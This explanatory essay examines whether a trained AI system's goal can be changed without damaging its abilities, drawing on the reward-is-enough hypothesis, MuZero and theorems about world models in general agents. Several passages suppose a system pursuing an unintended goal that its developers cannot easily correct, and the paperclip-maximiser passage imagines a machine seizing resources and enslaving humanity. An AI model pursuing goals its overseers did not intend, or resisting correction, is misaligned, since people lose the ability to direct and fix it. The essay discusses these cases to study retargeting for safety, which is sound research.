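# When goals and abilities are learned together: consequences for retargeting AI systems and for the orthogonality thesis

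## What does it mean to say that a training objective shapes a system's abilities?

Machine learning gives an artificial system its abilities and its goal in a single process. Engineers choose a training objective, a quantity that the system is trained to increase or decrease. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the system, often many billions of them, until the system does well by that measure. Engineers do not program the abilities directly. For example, a program that is trained at chess only on wins and losses learns to judge positions and look ahead because both help it win.

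If the same pressure produces a system's abilities and its goal, changing one may disturb the other. This matters for AI safety because several proposals for keeping advanced systems under human direction assume that people could retarget a capable system, which means giving it a different goal while it keeps its abilities. The obstacle is entanglement, where nobody can change a system's goal without changing its abilities, or the reverse. How entangled the goal and abilities are depends a good deal on how engineers built the system, as a toy example shows.

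### A robot in a corridor

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error. For example, a robot might move along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock on square 5. At each step the robot observes which square it is on, moves left or right, and receives a reward, which is a number that marks progress towards the task its designers specified. The reward is 1 for the step that reaches the dock, where the run ends, and 0 for every other step. The training objective is the total discounted reward, R₁ + 0.9 R₂ + 0.81 R₃ + …, in which each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier. A shorter route to the dock therefore scores higher than a longer one.

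The robot's learning can take several forms. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In larger problems the policy is usually a neural network, but a list of five entries is enough for this corridor, and after enough practice every entry reads "move right". A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the future reward from a situation or an action. With the discount above, square 4 is worth 1, square 3 is worth 0.9, square 2 is worth 0.81 and square 1 is worth about 0.73, so a robot that moves toward higher values reaches the dock.

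A world model is internal information that a system can use to predict the result of an action, such as that moving left from square 3 leads to square 2. A planner is a procedure that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results, which is also called search. It needs a world model to predict where each sequence of moves leads, and a rule for scoring those results.

Now suppose that the owner moves the dock to square 1. The robot with a world model and a planner needs only a new scoring rule that favours square 1. The corridor hasn't changed, so the model's predictions still hold, and the planner finds the way left at the first attempt. A robot with only a policy keeps moving right, although the two robots behaved identically before the move. The old value function is now misleading, because it gives its highest value to the square next to the old dock.

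The old goal can limit even the planning robot's knowledge, because it affects which data the robot collects. If the robot moved rightward from the start and never visited squares 1 and 2, its world model contains nothing about them.

Engineers still use policies and value functions because planning can take a lot of computation. Comparing sequences of moves takes almost no time in a corridor, but repeating the comparison at every step in a busy street takes a lot. A policy stores the result of that work for one goal, which makes it faster than planning but less flexible.

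The training objective is also different from the goal that the finished system pursues. Suppose a lamp hung over the dock throughout training. "Go to the dock", "go to the lamp" and "go right" would earn the same reward in every run, so the reward would not favour any of them. They would lead to different behaviour only if the setup changed, for example if someone moved the lamp. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) distinguish evolution, which optimises only for reproductive fitness, from the animals it produced, which seek food, water, company and sex. An animal need not represent reproduction as a goal, because pursuing these other things leads to offspring. Someone who knows the objective that shaped a system therefore knows something about the system's goal, but could still be wrong about what it is.

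### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes a bold hypothesis about the link between objective and ability, which is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment. Earlier research had tended to define a separate problem for each ability, such as object recognition for perception or parsing for language. On this view, a single generic objective is enough to produce most or all of these abilities, because an agent in a rich environment needs them to succeed.

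"Reward is enough" first gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger down, the squirrel must tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff about where its stores are when a thief may be watching. The second example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. It needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and motor control to handle them. Less obviously, it needs language to predict messes from conversation, and enough social skill to persuade small children to make less mess. The robot learns to converse and persuade because these abilities increase its reward, even though no designer asked for them.

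Silver and colleagues hypothesise that language would arise even when an agent is rewarded for something else, such as getting food. This is stronger than the trivial claim, which they set aside, that a designer can induce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance with a point for each grammatical sentence. The hypothesis covers any agent that is good at maximising reward, however it became so. They separately conjecture that an agent that learns to maximise reward by trial and error, in a rich enough environment, would in practice come to show general intelligence. They give no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

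AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is evidence that a training objective can shape a system's abilities. In Go, its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go programmers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these skills from that one reward signal, already integrated, and also found new openings. The same method applied to chess produced other abilities, such as judging the mobility of pieces.

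This shows that training on one sparse reward can produce many abilities. It is much weaker evidence that a different reward would have produced different abilities, because both games used the same reward and only the rules changed. The article's examples from nature have a similar weakness. Bats echolocate, whales sing and chimpanzees use tools, but these animals differ in body and habitat as well as in what rewards them.

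Limited capacity is a better reason to expect the reward to affect what an agent learns. Silver and colleagues point out that a rich environment contains far more to know than any agent can hold, so a person born in the Arctic must learn about polar bears and ice, while one born in Africa learns about lions and savannah. The same reasoning extends to rewards. If an agent has room for only part of what it could know, training will favour the part that helps it get reward.

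But Silver and colleagues also suggest that the path to general intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward. The squirrel would need perception and movement whether its reward were satiation, survival time or the avoidance of pain. They even suggest that whether intelligence emerges is often "orthogonal" to the agent's goal, so agents that pursue quite different rewards in quite different surroundings may end up with similar abilities. Their example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might have to understand tides, recruit people to help, invent quarrying technology and eventually found a corporation.

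The two claims are compatible if "similar abilities" means similar kinds of ability. Most ambitious goals in a complicated world will require perception, planning and persuasion, but what an agent perceives, plans with and knows will depend on its goal. The pebble collector would be an expert on beaches, and the kitchen robot on grease. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University lecture slides on the article, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. This seems right, because the demands of the world account for most of what the agents have in common. There are formal results on the narrower question of how much knowledge any one goal forces a system to acquire.

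### Two objections and their replies

Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximising reward can account for some abilities, including knowledge, learning and imitation, but they object to scalar reward, which is reward expressed as a single number. Most real decisions involve several objectives. The obvious way to combine them into one number is a weighted sum, but this is known to miss some good compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on speed and safety. If speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, the plans are worth 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). One of the two extreme plans is always worth at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan, although many people would prefer it.

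Silver and colleagues anticipated some of this. They hold that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem will cover the special cases. The three plans show only that a weighted sum fails. If the designer instead sets the reward at the end to the smaller of the two scores, the plans receive 0, 4 and 0, and maximizing that single number selects the balanced plan. But when safety and comfort both vary continuously, no single number can represent a strict priority for safety, under which any loss of safety outweighs every gain in comfort.

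Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to the brain, where a region behind the forehead seems to represent the values of food, drink and other goods on something like a common scale, but with relative values that shift as the animal gets hungry or thirsty. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single number that depends on the animal's state could shift in the same way.

Vamplew and colleagues make another point that survives these replies and bears directly on retargeting. An agent that receives separate rewards for speed and safety can learn about both, even if one currently counts for little, and can adapt almost immediately when the weights change. An agent that receives only the combined reward learns about one trade-off and has no basis for adapting to another. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a reward-maximising agent could conceivably develop separate internal rewards, as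 animals did through evolution, but they argue that it would have to modify its own internal structure to do so, when its designers could simply supply the separate rewards.

Another difficulty is that no single reward could feasibly teach some abilities. A young songbird has to learn to sing well and decide how to divide its day between practice and foraging. For the part of its brain that controls the voice, the useful signal rises as the song improves, but for the part that divides the day, it falls, because a bad singer gains most from practising. A single reward sent to the whole brain would therefore fail at one of the two tasks. Bird brains appear to solve this by sending different signals to different parts.

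Perception is a more serious case. Suppose every bad experience adjusted every connection in a camper's brain to make that experience less likely to recur, and he found a large spider on his sleeping bag. Some adjustments would lead him to close the tent properly. Others would make him worse at recognising spiders, which would also count as an improvement under this learning rule because seeing the spider upset him. An agent that learned all its beliefs from reward would be prone to wishful thinking. The remedy is to train perception and the world model on something else, such as the accuracy of their predictions.

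The best reply is that the hypothesis never excluded such arrangements. Silver and colleagues say that an effective agent may use additional signals from experience, for example by learning to predict its observations and planning with those predictions. They also allow the agent's internal reward to differ from the design goal, as long as it serves that goal. On this reading, the songbird's two signals are parts of a well-made reward maximiser.

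The reply saves the hypothesis by turning it into a somewhat weaker claim. If evolution or an engineer sets up the auxiliary signals, the reward explains why an ability exists, but the system learns the ability from those signals. This is fairly good news for retargeting, because a world model that learned from its own prediction errors was shaped less by the reward than a policy was, and is more likely to be useful under a new reward.

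### Orthogonality at design time and at run time

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. It concerns which combinations are possible and leaves open which ones a given training method is likely to produce. The pebble collector, a system that can run a corporation and whose goal is to collect round stones, would be an instance. Silver and colleagues offered that agent as an encouraging example, but Vamplew and colleagues note its resemblance to the paperclip maximiser. In that well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. In their preprint, Vamplew and colleagues called scalar reward an undesirable route to artificial general intelligence. In the journal version, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022)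 call it insufficient for a general intelligence aligned with human interests.

Philosophers still dispute the orthogonality thesis, and people on both sides often confuse two ideas. Design-time orthogonality is the claim that someone could build a capable system for any chosen goal. A finished system has run-time orthogonality if people can switch its goal while its abilities stay the same. Every robot in the corridor is compatible with design-time orthogonality, because a designer who wants a robot that goes to square 1 can train one. Only the robot with the planner has run-time orthogonality, and only for the squares it has visited.

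The robustness claim in *Reward is enough* is that agents trained with different rewards will develop similar abilities. This claim concerns the choice of reward before training, so it leaves open whether the pebble collector, once trained, could be retargeted to clean kitchens.

Retargeting needs the run-time property because it starts from a system that already exists. Suppose developers finish a long and costly training run and then discover that their system pursues something they never intended. If design-time orthogonality holds, they could have trained a different system, and may still do so by paying for another full training run, but they would rather correct the goal of the one they have. They can do this by replacing the system's scoring rule if it is separate from the world model and planner. But if the goal is implicit in millions of connections that also carry the system's skills,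 there is no such part to replace, and further training may damage the skills or leave the old goal partly in place.

Evidence of entanglement therefore does not refute the orthogonality thesis. A system could be extremely able, have collecting pebbles as its only goal, and be impossible to redirect. Run-time orthogonality also comes in degrees. Complete run-time orthogonality would take a lot of resources, since the system would have to learn and retain a great deal that is useless for its present goal in case a later goal requires it.

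### A company built on the hypothesis

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London firm based on reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes him as aiming for an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". He regards large language models as fundamentally limited because they start from human knowledge. The 2021 article already made a version of this argument when it said that a large data set on squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show all the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester.

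In April 2026 Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). The British government has also invested through its fund, Sovereign AI (2026), which offers the start-ups it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its infrastructure, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September it confirmed the hiring of six senior people with the title of cofounder. Four of them are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning.

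Huang and Lin, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the intended system will have no pre-training and no imitation, and will learn only from the consequences of its own actions. Pre-training is the stage in which a language model learns to predict a vast quantity of text. The people who wrote that text had many different purposes, so the model picks up knowledge that no single goal selected. A system without pre-training would get its knowledge by acting under a reward its designers chose, so the reward would influence what it explored and therefore what it came to know.

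That is an investor's account of a plan, and the finished design may differ. Still, entanglement seems a greater danger for such a system than for a language model. World models might reduce the danger. The Decoder reports that they are central to a 2025 paper in which Silver and Sutton set out the same programme. In the corridor example, the world model was the part that stayed useful when the dock moved, but only if the robot had at some point gone left.

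## How much of the world does a system learn when it is trained for one goal?

The planning robot in the corridor had a world model with gaps only at squares it had never visited. A world model can also lack facts about places the system has visited many times, if those facts never affected its reward. For example, a robot that passes the same painting every day on the way to its dock doesn't need to remember the picture. How much a system must learn about its surroundings therefore depends on its goals. Researchers have proved that an agent can ignore a great deal if it has one goal, but very little if it has many.

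### Models that are accurate only about value

Engineers who build a planning agent have to decide what its world model should predict. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, propose that it should capture only what matters for planning. They make this precise with the Bellman update, a standard step in calculating a value function. Take a policy π and any function v that gives a number to each state, where a state is a complete description of the situation. The Bellman update of v at state s is

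(T_π v)(s) = the expected value of r + γ v(s′).

Here r is the reward for the action that π chooses in s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is the discount, which was 0.9 in the corridor. The update adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. Repeating it many times turns any starting function into the true value function of π.

A learned model predicts r and s′, and these predictions determine its updates. For a given set of policies and set of functions, the model is value equivalent to the environment if its updates match the environment's for every policy and function in those sets.

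Suppose the corridor also had two side doors, one to room A and one to room B, and both rooms were empty and impossible to leave. The robot can't reach its dock from either room, so both are worth 0, and the update for going through either door is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. A model that swaps the two rooms still gets every value right, even though it is wrong about where the doors lead. Now add to the set a function that gives 1 to room A and 0 to room B. The real update for the door to room A becomes 0.9, but the swapped model still produces 0, so it fails the test. Larger sets rule out more models in this way, and when every policy and every function is included, only the perfect model passes.

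Grimm and colleagues then replace the freely chosen functions with the policies' true values under the agent's reward. A model is a *proper* value-equivalent model for a set of policies if it assigns each of them its true value in every state. Several models can meet this condition even when the set contains every possible policy, as in the example of the swapped rooms. All of these models are good enough for planning, because the best policy in any of them is also the best policy in the real environment.

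So an agent can plan perfectly for one reward with a model that is wrong in many respects. The same model may fail when the reward changes. If the owner now wants the robot to go to room A, a planner that uses the swapped model will send it through the wrong door.

### What MuZero's model has to predict

MuZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero used the rules of each game to look ahead, whereas MuZero has to learn its own model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's three connected parts. The first turns an observation, such as a Go board or a video-game screen, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a policy,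 meaning how strongly to favour each action.

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions inside the model and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The search uses the predicted policy to decide which actions to try, and the predicted rewards and values to score them. The model therefore only has to get reward, value and policy right for the search to work, and doesn't have to predict what the future board will look like.

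The training objective matches this. MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs its model through the same actions for five steps, and adds up the errors:

loss = the sum over steps of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a small penalty on large weights.

MuZero's reward targets come from the game, and its value and policy targets come largely from its own search and from later rewards. The loss does not penalise failing to predict the next screen, and the hidden state need not match the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. Grimm and colleagues later showed that, under mild assumptions, this loss is an upper limit on the error in proper value equivalence, so reducing the loss lowers the maximum possible error.

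MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without knowing the rules of any of these games. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them. In Go, the model still worked in much longer searches than MuZero had used in training. With ten seconds per move instead of about a tenth of a second, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero did with perfect knowledge of the rules. Extra search helped much less in the Atari games, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

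### MuZero's model away from its usual behaviour

All of these results come from an agent that searches mainly among moves it already favours. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on other courses of action. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Atari Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions produced.

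The model evaluated the agent's own behaviour almost exactly over short stretches, but its errors grew steadily as the predictions reached up to ten steps ahead. The next test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games. In all three games, the model made larger errors on sequences that the agent was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to get stronger with more training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent would learn later.

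This had a large effect on planning. To make MuZero's search rely only on the model, He and colleagues gave every action equal weight instead of letting the predicted policy steer the search. They also scored positions by random play inside the model instead of using the learned values. In Cart Pole the agent still behaved somewhat reasonably, but did far worse than the same search with a perfect model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. Restoring the predicted policy improved the search, partly by keeping it to actions that the model predicted well. He and colleagues speculate that the model helps MuZero mostly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, and much less by letting it discover new behaviour through simulation.

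The evidence bears on retargeting only indirectly, since the reward stayed the same in every test. But a new goal will usually require actions that the old policy rarely took, and the model was least accurate for those actions. The old policy could no longer guide the search, because it would favour actions that serve the old goal. The model would also have to predict a new reward from hidden states learned for the old one.

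The errors could have come from the narrow objective or from narrow experience. A model that predicted every pixel would probably also do badly on actions it had seldom seen. He and colleagues did not compare MuZero with such a model, though they suspect a model trained on a richer signal would generalise better when data are scarce. They also warn that their conclusions do not apply directly to versions of MuZero with additional training signals.

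### The coin and the box

A simple example separates the effect of the goal from the effect of limited experience. A robot travels down a hallway and receives a reward only for reaching a coin at the end. On the way it passes a box, which is red or blue with equal chance and never blocks its path. Over many trips, the robot's camera captures thousands of these boxes, so it has plenty of data about them.

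Suppose the robot's encoder, which turns the camera image into a hidden state, keeps the robot's position and drops the colour of the box. Each position is worth the same whether the box is red or blue, so the robot can still predict reward, value and policy perfectly. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if a state has two parts, x and y, and y makes no difference to the value of any policy in the chosen set, then a proper value-equivalent model can be wrong about y in any way. The result depends on which policies are in the set. If a policy collected the coin only after red boxes, its value would depend on colour, and a model would need the colour to evaluate it. But a policy doesn't have to look at the box to be good at reaching the coin.

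Now the owner wants the robot to sort the boxes, red to the left and blue to the right. She keeps the encoder and adds a new planner with unlimited computing power. The planner receives the same hidden state for a red box as for a blue one, so it sends the box left with some probability q in both cases. It is correct with probability q when the box is red and 1 − q when the box is blue. Its overall chance of success is

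½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

No planner can beat 50%, because the encoder has discarded the information before planning starts. Telling the robot after each box whether it was right would not help unless the encoder could change. The owner has to retrain the encoder, which should take little training here because the camera still records colours and only one distinction is missing. A system that had discarded thousands of distinctions could need much more.

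Training for one goal doesn't necessarily make a system discard whatever the goal doesn't require. In the example, an encoder that kept the colour would earn exactly the same reward. A large network with spare capacity may well keep it, for instance because the features that help it find the walls also respond to coloured surfaces. The pressure to drop useless information comes mainly from limited capacity, and perhaps a little from penalties such as the one on large weights in MuZero's loss. Value equivalence therefore describes the minimum information a system needs to do its task perfectly. Most real systems probably contain more, but nobody can count on that including the information a new goal requires.

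### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent that has to be good at many goals must learn much more about the world than an agent trained for one goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any such general agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its design and however it learned.

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and no built-in reward, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, though this may take luck and repeated attempts. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability p. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

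The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into a sequence that must be completed in order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, n. Goals can also be joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out five repair steps in order or to find an engineer and raise the alarm.

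A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that chooses actions based on a description of the goal and everything that has happened so far. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. For example, if the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The definition requires only this level of success, so the agent need not plan, hold beliefs or satisfy any axioms of rational choice.

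Theorem 1 in the paper concerns any such agent with n greater than 1. From the agent's policy alone, an observer can calculate an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5, this limit is 0.10 if the agent handles goals of depth 51 perfectly, and 0.05 if it handles goals of depth 201 perfectly. At depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.5, it is 0.14. The length of the goals therefore affects the limit more than the agent's reliability does. An agent that performs well below the best possible level must still have an accurate model if it is competent at long enough sequences.

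Rare events are an exception. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the limit on error for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a failure rate above zero, or with a limited depth of goals, may not have learned some unlikely transitions.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals and watching which alternative it chooses. For example, a robot might push a heavy door that opens 30% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure asks the robot to press a green or red button and then push the door 25 times, returning to the door after each push. The robot succeeds if it presses green and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than *k* times.

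The robot cannot influence the number of openings after it presses a button, so it should press the button for whichever alternative is more likely to come true. The chance of at most 6 openings in 25 pushes is 0.34, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.51. A perfect agent therefore presses red for every k up to 6 and green from 7 onwards. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/25, or 0.28. Twenty-five attempts make a goal of depth 51, because each attempt involves two sub-goals and the choice of button adds one.

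A less reliable agent gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may choose the worse alternative as long as its chance is at least half that of the better one. It could then switch to green as early as 6 or as late as 8, so the observer's estimate would be between 0.24 and 0.32. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result produces a complete model. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at a fairly small set of bets like these, not at every possible goal.

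Richens and colleagues observe that planning calculates a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and the environment. Their procedure infers the environment from the agent's policy and goals. An observer generally needs to see an agent act in several environments to identify its goal, and similarly needs to see it pursue several goals to identify the environment.

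Earlier theorists made a similar claim on weaker grounds. The good regulator theorem of 1970 is famous for the idea that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes only that a certain kind of controller acts predictably, with the controller's policy counted as the model. By that standard, a controller that did the same thing in every state would qualify, so the robot that always moves right would be a model of its corridor.

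### Short-sighted agents and blurred vision

Theorem 2 shows that depth is essential by considering myopic agents, whose goals must all be achieved immediately after their first action. Such an agent can behave perfectly even if nothing about the size of any transition probability can be inferred from its policy. A robot that wants a door open at the next step has to know which action is most likely to open it, but not whether that action works 30% or 90% of the time. Longer goals require the agent to weigh one probability against another, so it needs to know their values.

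Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent learned from longer records of random behaviour, it became competent at deeper goals. It never satisfied the conditions of Theorem 1, because at every depth it failed completely on some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, so good average performance was enough in this small environment. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as expected from the theorem. The random behaviour also gave the agent experience of actions that a single-minded agent would rarely try, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents whose goal determines what they explore.

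Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original assumptions, including the assumption that the agent never chooses at random. If the agent can choose at random, the result holds only when the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that picked a button by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the door.

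The other assumption was that the agent sees the true state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without it, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The definition does not penalise delay, so after pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door 25 times. It only needs to have made the right bet at the start. The goals also refer to true states, so the agent may achieve one without noticing. If goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the result would fail in a world where every state looks the same, and Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for slowness might also break it.

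In the extension, the failure rate compares an agent with the best that any policy could do with the same observations. If the coin-and-box robot has a colour-blind camera, the best possible rate of correct sorting is 50%, so a robot that guesses has a failure rate of zero on that task. It could satisfy the theorem and have learned that exactly half of all boxes are red, but be unable to tell whether the box in front of it is red. More generally, an agent can know how the world behaves without being able to recognise the particular facts that a new goal depends on.

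Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The original bets combine a huge number of alternatives, because 25 pushes can turn out in 2²⁵, or about 33 million, ways. It is enough to have the agent choose between two specific sequences of outcomes. For example, the robot could choose between the door opening twice in a row, which has a chance of 0.09, and the door staying shut several times in a row. It would prefer six failures, with a chance of about 0.12, but not seven, with a chance of 0.08. Those two choices show that the door's probability of opening on each push is between about 0.29 and 0.32. With these simpler goals, the number needed for each transition grows only in proportion to the depth, and for agents that do not randomise, the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

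### How far the theorem reaches

These results are consistent with value equivalence. The robot with the coin has only one goal and would go to the coin whatever the chance of a red box, so we can't infer that chance from its behaviour. An agent has to know about colour only if it is competent at goals that depend on colour.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis lies between the two cases. The kitchen robot has only one reward, but it must master so many tasks to obtain it that its situation may closely resemble having many goals. The proof partly supports this comparison because it works on one transition at a time. If an agent is good at bets about the door, that is enough to show that it knows about the door, whatever else it can or can't do. Richens and colleagues also expect that other sets of tasks would lead to the same conclusion. If they are right, an agent trained on a single demanding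 reward would have to learn about the parts of the world that its subtasks depend on.

Nobody has proved this, and it would not give the kitchen robot a complete model. The robot's subtasks all serve cleanliness, so they may never depend on which child is telling the truth or what the post contains. The robot also has no input through which an observer could give it new goals and watch it choose. The theorem assumes such an input, so it guarantees nothing about a finished system with one fixed goal. It is also less helpful for retargeting than it first appears, because an agent that satisfies its conditions can already switch among a wide range of goals when someone describes them to it. How to build such an agent, and what resources that would take, is a design question.

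Theorem 1 is also limited to world models that a policy holds implicitly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including learned simulators as well as these implicit models. Suppose the robot at the door worked from a long table listing which button to press for each k. The table would determine the probability to within the stated error, but no entry would read 0.3, and no planner inside the robot could look the number up. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, which the agent might not use for planning or anything else.

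An outsider could still extract the model and give it to a separate planner with a different goal. This would reuse the agent's knowledge without changing the agent, and Richens and colleagues hope extracted models could help people check what capable agents are about to do. In their small test environment, the observer must estimate 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, each from a series of bets. The method also requires a list of all the states, and nobody has such a list for a kitchen. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable procedures to future work.

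Even perfect extraction would recover only how the environment responds to actions. An agent with a new goal also needs perception, just as a person who has moved house needs to recognise the new front door. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to a changed environment requires more of an agent than adapting to a new goal. The agent needs to know which features of the environment cause which others, and a model that only predicts what follows each action does not always specify this.

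## Can a learning system be designed so that its goal can be changed later, and what does that cost?

Engineers know several ways to build an agent that accepts new goals after training. The designs differ in when the agent works out how to pursue a goal. A planner does this after it receives the goal, which takes computation every time it acts. Other designs do most of this work in advance for a range of goals, which takes more data and memory and still leaves some goals out.

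### A planner with a replaceable reward function

The corridor robot with a planner separates its goal from its abilities most completely. Its owner can give it any goal she can write as a score on the world model's predictions, as long as the model is accurate wherever the new goal leads the robot.

Planning for a new goal can take a lot of computing time. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, using a simulated human body with 69 motor controls. They gave a widely used planning method an error-free world model, the true dynamics of the simulation. It took at least 30 minutes to produce 300 steps of movement, or ten seconds of simulated time. A system trained in advance for many goals took 12 seconds, including the time to work out what a new reward required. The planner earned about 18% more reward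 than that system, but 29% less than agents trained separately on each task. When the same planner had to use a learned model, it did badly on every task. The timings depend partly on how the researchers implemented each method, but a 150-fold difference matters for a robot that has to keep its balance.

### Policies that take the goal as an input

The corridor robot could also learn a goal-conditioned policy. If it trained with its dock on each of the five squares in turn, and always received the number of the dock's square, it would learn to go left or right according to that number. A universal value function also takes the goal as an input. It estimates the future reward from a state *s* if the goal is *g*, whereas an ordinary value function has only one goal built in.

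The owner of such a robot can change its goal instantly, without a planner. But the single network that turns goals and observations into actions has learned to handle only the kind of goal it practised, so the owner can enter "4" but not "stay off square 4". Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that designers of these agents must define a family of tasks in advance. For example, an agent whose goals are target states can't handle a reward spread over many states.

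Such an agent can also be much worse than a specialist at the goals it did practise. In the humanoid experiments, the best goal-conditioned policy reached its target pose in 44% of trials, compared with 98% for agents trained on one pose each.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the value function into a part that depends on the world and a part that depends on the goal. The designer chooses some features, which are quantities the agent can measure at each step, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

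r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

Here φ is the list of features and w is a list of weights, which states the goal. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards:

ψ^π(s, a) = the expected value of φ (next step) + γ φ (one step later) + γ² φ (two steps later) + …

The same weights apply at every step, so they can come outside the sum. The value of the action is then

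Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

The agent can learn ψ by the usual methods for learning values, treating each feature as a reward. When the goal changes, it only has to multiply the stored totals by the new weights.

Suppose a robot gathers fuel and picks up at most one item per step. Its two features count the coal and the wood it picks up. It has learned one policy that is best for coal, with expected totals of 8 coal and 1 wood, and another that is best for wood, with expected totals of 2 coal and 6 wood.

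| Weights (coal, wood) | Value of the coal policy | Value of the wood policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 2 | Coal |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 6 | Wood |
| (−1, 1) | −8 + 1 = −7 | −2 + 6 = 4 | Wood |

The robot never trained for the goal in the last row, where every piece of coal subtracts a point, but it can choose the better policy without any new experience. It will still pick up some coal, because the wood policy was trained with no reward or penalty for coal. A robot trained for this goal might collect the same wood, leave the coal alone and score 6.

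The agent can do better by comparing its policies again at every step. With weights of (1, 1), the coal policy is worth 9 at the start and the wood policy 8, so the robot sets off for the coal. Once the coal has run out, the remaining totals might be (0, 1) for the coal policy and (0, 5) for the wood policy. The robot then switches, and ends up with more than either policy would have earned alone. Barreto and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses in this way never does worse than its best stored policy, apart from errors in its value estimates. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new goal:

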